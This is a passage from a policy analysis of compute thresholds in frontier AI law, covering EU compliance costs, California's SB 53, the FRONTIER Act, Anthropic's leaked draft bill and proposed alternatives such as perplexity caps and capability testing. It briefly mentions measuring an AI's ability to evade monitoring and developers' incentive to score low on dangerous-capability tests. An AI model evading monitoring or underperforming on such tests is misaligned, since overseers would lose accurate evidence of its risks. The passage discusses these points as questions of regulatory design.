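The EU's main official estimate of compliance costs covers high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the general-purpose models at issue in this debate. It comes from the impact assessment that the Commission published in April 2021 with its original proposal for the AI Act, which had no rules for general-purpose models. For an average system worth €170,000, the estimate was €6,000–7,000 for compliance, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification.

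The law requires a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000–330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to run it. The Center for Data Innovation then warned that a small firm could have to pay up to €400,000. The researchers who did the study replied that this exaggerated the typical burden, partly because many firms already have such a system.

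The closest American figure comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. The department estimated that companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which is $750,000 at $150 an hour. It never finalised the rule. California's fiscal analyses of bills estimate costs to the state, not to companies.

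These costs are small compared with the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The most expensive quality management system would add about half a percent to that, and the American reports would add about 1% even if one company wrote all of them. For a 10^25 FLOP run, which costs about $7 million, the same system would add roughly 5%.

The figures exclude the most expensive work: testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model parameters from theft and paying outside auditors. Running a test such as AISI's simulated attacks can cost little, but building one can take months. The $10 million a year used in earlier examples is far above any of these estimates, though it could be realistic for the continuous outside assessment that the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers.

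Established developers already had much of what the laws require in place before they took effect. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. Anthropic was not a neutral source, but the public record supports its claim. By the end of 2025, the research organisation METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. A new developer would have to create the same procedures from scratch, so complying would cost it more even if the same rules apply to everyone.

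### Who signed Europe's code of practice

Developers can show they meet the EU's duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed either. All of these companies must still obey the Act, but those that did not sign must prove their compliance in some other way.

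The cost of compliance doesn't explain these choices well. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which demands the most work, but rejected the two easier chapters, complaining in particular about copyright. Meta declined to sign even though it can afford compliance better than almost any other company.

Many of the signatories were small European companies that had never trained a model anywhere near 10^25 FLOP. This fits the theory that small firms will volunteer for a public standard to win customers' trust, but it is weak evidence because signing added little to their obligations. They would never have to follow the safety chapter, and the Act already imposes transparency and copyright duties on any of them that provide a general-purpose model.

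A signature is also weak evidence of a developer's later conduct. About a third of the required summaries of training data were still missing in 2026, by AIAL's count.

### Releases and disclosure

Several developers have kept models out of Europe, but the best-known cases began before August 2025. Meta's licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 and for Llama 4 gave no rights to developers based in the EU. Meta had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute at the time was over the use of personal data for training.

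The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its licence for Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. That model has 52 billion active parameters and trained on 7 trillion tokens:

6 × (52 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so Tencent was not trying to avoid the duties that apply above it. To attribute such decisions to a threshold, researchers would have to show that developers withhold models just above it more often than similar models just below it.

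No compute threshold lay behind the most prominent restricted release of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, either.

Developers have meanwhile become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the size of the fall is uncertain because the 2025 index used some different questions and covered some different companies. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

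Thresholds give developers another reason to keep their training compute secret, but competition was already a sufficient reason. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, before any of these thresholds existed. The laws do little to reduce this secrecy. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute, and the figures reported under EU law go to officials. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would bar outside evaluators from disclosing a model's size or cost, so the public still could not check which models were above the threshold.

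### Looking for models just under a line

Secrecy makes bunching almost impossible to detect from outside. If a normal year would produce five models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, chance alone would often change that to three or seven. Outside estimates of compute add further error. With Epoch AI's average error, a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

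Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. It probably wasn't trying to avoid the threshold, since the better returns from reasoning training are enough to explain the lower compute. Some of the models reportedly took considerably less, whereas a developer avoiding the threshold would go as close to it as possible. Avoidance would also save Anthropic very little work, since it publishes long reports on its models anyway, and it has asked Congress for a threshold ten times lower.

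The FRONTIER Act could create a more worrying kind of avoidance by giving developers a reason to cut the safety spending it is meant to encourage. The bill's text (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending. A developer with $100 million in revenue that has spent $980 million on development over 36 months would pass $1 billion if it spent another $30 million on safety testing. It would then become a "large" developer with yearly audits. Congress could remove this incentive by leaving safety work out of the total.

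### Safety practice on both sides of the line

Safety grades from just before SB 53 took effect differed more between individual companies than between developers above and below the thresholds, so they give little sign that the thresholds picked out careful developers or made developers careful. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, which had trained models far above 10^26 FLOP, was in the D range with Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

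Developers of larger models are not consistently more transparent. IBM, which mostly makes small models, came top of the 2025 transparency index with 95 points, and xAI was joint last with 14. Cohere, the Korean company Naver and the start-up Magic had all published safety policies, though no threshold law required them to. These policies show what companies promise, but a small developer with a good policy may still test very little.

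SB 53's main addition is California's power to fine large developers that break their own frameworks. An early dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

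The case suggests that outsiders can use a published framework to hold a developer to account. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, or more vaguely, because the law fines them for breaking commitments they write themselves.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviews SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes the law as a way of collecting evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. Ten months after the law took effect, the paper still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It calls on California to build its capacity for evaluation and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

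Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, which is a favourable verdict on the law's design more than on its results. They have some ties to the industry, since one of the writers has moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI. Better evidence should follow in 2027, when California must start publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents developers report.

### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

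Anthropic turned its June 2026 proposal for federal duties above 10^25 FLOP into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft does not mention Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, soon confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

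*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that would have outside evaluators assess the most powerful models every 180 days and would let a federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

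Sacks discussed the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

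The draft's $500 million revenue test makes the objection much weaker, but Sacks is right that the draft reaches small companies. Rijo describes two tiers, and the lower one covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations. Under the leaked text, a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget would become a "frontier developer" as soon as it began a large enough training run. The June proposal would have left the same start-up out altogether.

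According to Rijo's summary, the safety plans, incident reports and paid evaluators are duties for the biggest laboratories, so the revenue test should spare start-ups most of the expense. June's alternative test, $1 billion a year in research spending, hardly changes this, because a company with that budget is not the struggling newcomer that Sacks describes.

The factor of 100 fits only the largest models. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, exceeds the proposed threshold by a factor of about 50, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceed it by a factor of less than ten.

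Sacks's use of "eventually" is more convincing. If compute keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a 10^25 FLOP run will cost under $1 million in about six years, which many start-ups could afford. The draft also counts fine-tuning and other later changes towards the total. If a company that fine-tunes somebody else's large model counts as having trained it, the lower tier could quickly cover a great many firms.

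Safety advocates, by contrast, thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department would not be able to set standards for evaluators later, and the bill would override state laws on frontier safety, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

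The advocates also thought that the draft made a dangerous model too hard to stop. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that only Commerce could suspend a model, and that it would have to persuade a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The court would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

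Some of this departs from what Anthropic proposed in June. It suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and having the government rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies could not choose a lenient evaluator. It also said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed. The court procedure was among the more restrained of several options in the June document.

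Cimino conceded part of the criticism, saying Anthropic would rewrite the language on state laws to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking models as a guard against abuse, but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino also thought it was probably time to revisit the definition of catastrophic harm, which came from California law. Mowshowitz found the reply inadequate and argued that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

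Sacks and the safety advocates can both be right, because Sacks objects to which developers the bill covers and the advocates object to what it requires of them. Light duties for a start-up above 10^25 FLOP would fit Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude proxy should trigger only modest obligations. That principle does not support weak audits for the leading developers, whose models have already shown dangerous capabilities in tests. The draft is also mixed evidence on regulatory capture. It would bring small rivals under the law, but its most valuable concessions, easy audits and a high bar for suspension, would go to companies as large as Anthropic.

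### Have the laws made AI more concentrated?

Frontier AI was already concentrated when these laws took effect. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of businesses' spending on language models in 2025, up from 69% in 2023. In 2025, SB 53 was not yet in force and the EU's duties had applied for only a few months, so a further rise in 2026 would continue a trend that began before the laws took effect.

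Concentration has not kept OpenAI in the lead, either. By the same estimates, its share fell from 50% to 27% over those two years, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

To find out whether the laws have changed what developers do, researchers would need to compare developers that the laws affect differently. Comparing states will not work, because developers offer the same models across the country. Comparing companies just above and below California's $500 million revenue line is more promising, but only a handful are near it. If developers begin to launch models later in Europe, or not at all, researchers could also compare Europe with other places, but they would have to rule out privacy and competition law as causes.

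The number of new developers is probably a better measure than market share, since fixed costs harm competition by keeping newcomers out, but that number is very small. Suppose two new developers a year would normally pass 10^26 FLOP, and a law cuts this to one. After five years there would be about five newcomers instead of ten. Even if the law had no effect, there would be five or fewer about 7% of the time, so researchers still could not be confident that the law was responsible.

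No one has proved that threshold laws have already made the AI industry more concentrated. The laws are too new, and there are too few companies, for market data to settle the question soon. As with bunching, companies' internal plans could be better evidence, especially those of a start-up that planned a training run above a threshold and then shrank it or sold itself to a larger company. Regulators could ask for these records in confidence, along with the compute figures that developers no longer publish.

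## Proposed alternatives to a fixed threshold

Most proposals to replace a fixed compute threshold adjust the threshold, let developers contest it, or measure something other than compute. A good replacement would track hazard more closely than compute does, let developers know in time whether it applies to them, and avoid favoring large firms over small ones. None of the proposals below does well on all three criteria.

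### What California's advisers recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, describes four things a threshold can measure: the developer (its staff or revenue), the cost of building the model, the model's test results, and its impact, such as the number of users. The report recommends choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose, such as revenue for a law meant to spare start-ups or test results for a law against misuse.

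The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises against using training compute alone and would accept it at most as a quick first filter. It also cautions against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, and a test of total revenue can cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report was published, adds a second test to compute for its heavier duties, but that test is gross revenue.

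The timing of a measurement also limits which duties it can trigger. A developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after the model is in use that those rules apply. Outsiders must also be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them, and many produced no evidence of complying.

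### Lines that follow the largest training run

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a threshold that rises slowly. Regulators would test every model above it and, if they found nothing dangerous, raise it. Only a handful of the largest developers would ever have to comply. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that smaller developers soon reach the same capability with less compute, so a rising threshold would cover only the firms that already test their models thoroughly.

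Transformer's version depends on test results, which makes it safer than a threshold that moves automatically. An automatic threshold could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect this design to keep the number of new models covered each year roughly steady. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP from July 2025 to September 2026, while the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 16 points. If one developer then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, and almost every existing model would become exempt even though it was no safer than before.

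If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, developers would struggle to know where it was, because their rivals keep secret how much compute they use. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish the threshold once a year, but anyone could then multiply it by ten to learn the size of the leader's largest run.

A relative threshold helps competition in one respect because it exempts developers that are far behind the leaders. But it is of little use in a law concerned with a fixed level of danger.

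### Presumptions that a developer can rebut

The EU's procedure lets a developer contest the presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP, and lets the Commission designate a model below that threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation approves of the EU's comparison with the most advanced models because it keeps the definition up to date. But the comparison also lets a model qualify for exemption because others have overtaken it, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

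Timing is a problem both for exempting models above the threshold and for designating models below it. A developer can submit forecasts before training, but the best evidence for an exemption is the finished model's test results. The AI Act creates a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold, but the panel also needs evidence. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered any model as capable as those at the compute threshold. Developers would have been responsible for recognising such models themselves.

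The right to contest the presumption is most useful to a developer that has spent heavily on a mediocre model. Leading developers can more easily afford lawyers, but they have almost no chance of winning an exemption. The right also reduces the notch, the jump in costs at the threshold. If crossing the threshold costs $10 million and a developer has an even chance of an exemption before those costs begin, its expected cost falls to $5 million plus the cost of applying. The saving is smaller under the EU's procedure because the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

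### Powers to move the line

The AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the EU's legislators. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let officials only raise the thresholds, although the aim, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, is to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

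A power only to increase the compute threshold can't achieve that aim if training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2027, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year:

2027: 2 × 10^26 FLOP

2028: 2 × 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP

2029: 2 × 10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The bill's threshold of 10^26 covers the model in 2027 but not in 2028. Officials could then keep or raise the threshold, but neither would bring the model back under the law. They would have to lower it to about 2 × 10^25 to cover the 2029 version. Slower progress would only delay the problem.

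Because officials have no power to lower the threshold, a mistaken increase would also be hard to undo. If they raised it to 10^27 and a much more efficient training method appeared the next year, they would apparently need Congress to restore the old figure. Cautious officials might therefore refuse even sensible increases.

Barring an agency from lowering the threshold assures small developers that the agency can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. The agency could still raise the threshold to exempt models that the law covers needlessly. Congress could allow reductions and keep most of that assurance by setting a minimum threshold, for example 10^25 FLOP.

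A weakness of the Commission's broader power is that the Commission might not use it, and so far it has not changed the 10^25 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues would also let officials replace compute with another measure, since a better compute threshold can't help once compute stops being informative.

### Triggers based on tested capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also treats compute as a first filter, after which tested capabilities should determine which models need more safeguards. The paper argues that regulators would ideally use risk itself, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. But it considers estimates of the risk from AI still too unreliable for this.

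One proposal is to use risk limits indirectly. A regulator would decide how much additional risk of, say, a successful biological attack is acceptable, then work out which model abilities would push the risk above that limit. Developers would test their models for those abilities. This would track hazard better than any measure of resources, because a test of the finished model reflects the effects of distillation, reasoning training and data selection.

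However, by the time a developer learns from tests that its model is dangerous, it has already trained the model, and someone may have stolen the parameters. Testing before release can still stop the developer from publishing the parameters, which is irreversible, but rules about security during training need an earlier trigger.

Testing also costs developers money even when their models turn out to be harmless. If a thorough set of tests costs $2 million, that is about 3% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at Heim and Koessler's prices, but almost 30 times the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run, which is only about $70,000. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies. This is a strong argument for some kind of filter, although regulators could reduce the burden by paying for the tests.

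Experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the AI research community use its largest conference to settle which evaluations are valid and what they cost. It also suggests studying thresholds that combine compute with test results. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly. Developers will have a reason to score low on the tests no matter who writes them, so outsiders would have to run or check the important ones.

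### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed a measure that lies between compute and tested capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

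Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and to pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea. They proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

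Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with half the compute, the compute total falls but the model's perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity limit would not become outdated in the same way. A METR staff member makes a similar point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also forecast loss before a large run.

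Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic calculates:

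| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

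Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, since a developer can shift a model's loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss might even increase the danger by pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning.

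Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would not prevent. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that this estimate would hold exactly, because developers under a cap would put more effort into improving models in other ways.

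Halving the pace could still be valuable, but perplexity is currently a poor basis for a law. Each developer tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare the results or easily check them. Loss on code is also a weak measure of what a model knows about viruses. A common cap would hold back the leaders while others caught up, which may explain why OpenAI stresses that every leading developer must accept it.

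Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. That would make the results more credible but the rule more complicated.

### Rules for companies, and duties that rise in steps

A law could regulate a company as a whole once it spends enough on AI. The warning from California's advisers applies less to AI spending than to headcount or total revenue, because AI spending excludes a company's other business. If the duties covered all of a company's models, the company could not escape them by dividing its compute among several models or distilling a large model into a small one. The duties could also cover models that the company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach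 by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but its tiers still depend partly on compute.

A threshold could instead apply to a company's spending. A company usually knows its spending well before it finishes a model, and an auditor can check the accounts. This threshold would exempt newcomers with small budgets, but it would also exempt a small firm that cheaply distils a hazardous model.

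Duties that rise in steps address avoidance more than hazard. In the earlier example of a $10 million compliance cost at 10^26 FLOP, some developers would cut their training runs by more than a third to stay below the threshold. If lawmakers instead imposed duties costing $1 million at 10^26 FLOP, another $3 million at 3 × 10^26 and another $6 million at 6 × 10^26, the same formula implies that no developer would cut its run by more than about 15% to avoid a step. This is because each step is small compared with the cost of a run at that size.

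The drawback is that the full duties begin only at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any known training run has used. Starting the steps lower would cover more models, but the first duties would have to be very cheap. The equivalent first step at 10^25 FLOP would cost only $100,000, which would pay for a notification and a short report but not for extensive testing. The FRONTIER Act's duties are also cumulative, but its steps are large, especially the top tier's continuous outside assessment.

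### Two models under two designs

Suppose one developer uses distillation and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to make an open-weight model that can write working attacks on widely used software. Another uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to make a general-purpose model that turns out to be mediocre and has no dangerous capabilities.

The EU's rebuttable presumption covers the large model before training begins. If compliance costs $10 million a year and the Commission takes six months to grant an exemption, the developer spends $5 million needlessly, or about 4% of its $140 million training cost. The small model has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it, and thousands of people may have downloaded it before anyone notices what it can do.

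A law that required capability tests before the release of every general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP would treat both models correctly, if the tests were reliable. The large model would pass after $2 million of testing, and its developer would have no further duties. The small model would fail before release. Testing it would cost its developer more than training it did ($1.4 million, excluding payments for access to the stronger model).

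The same law would also apply to many harmless models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and testing them all at $2 million each would have cost $648 million. Testing only the 33 on its list above 10^25 FLOP would have cost $66 million, but a filter at that level would exempt the small hazardous model. Cheaper tests would allow a lower filter. At $100,000 each, testing all 324 models would cost about $32 million, roughly half the cost of testing the largest 33 at $2 million each.
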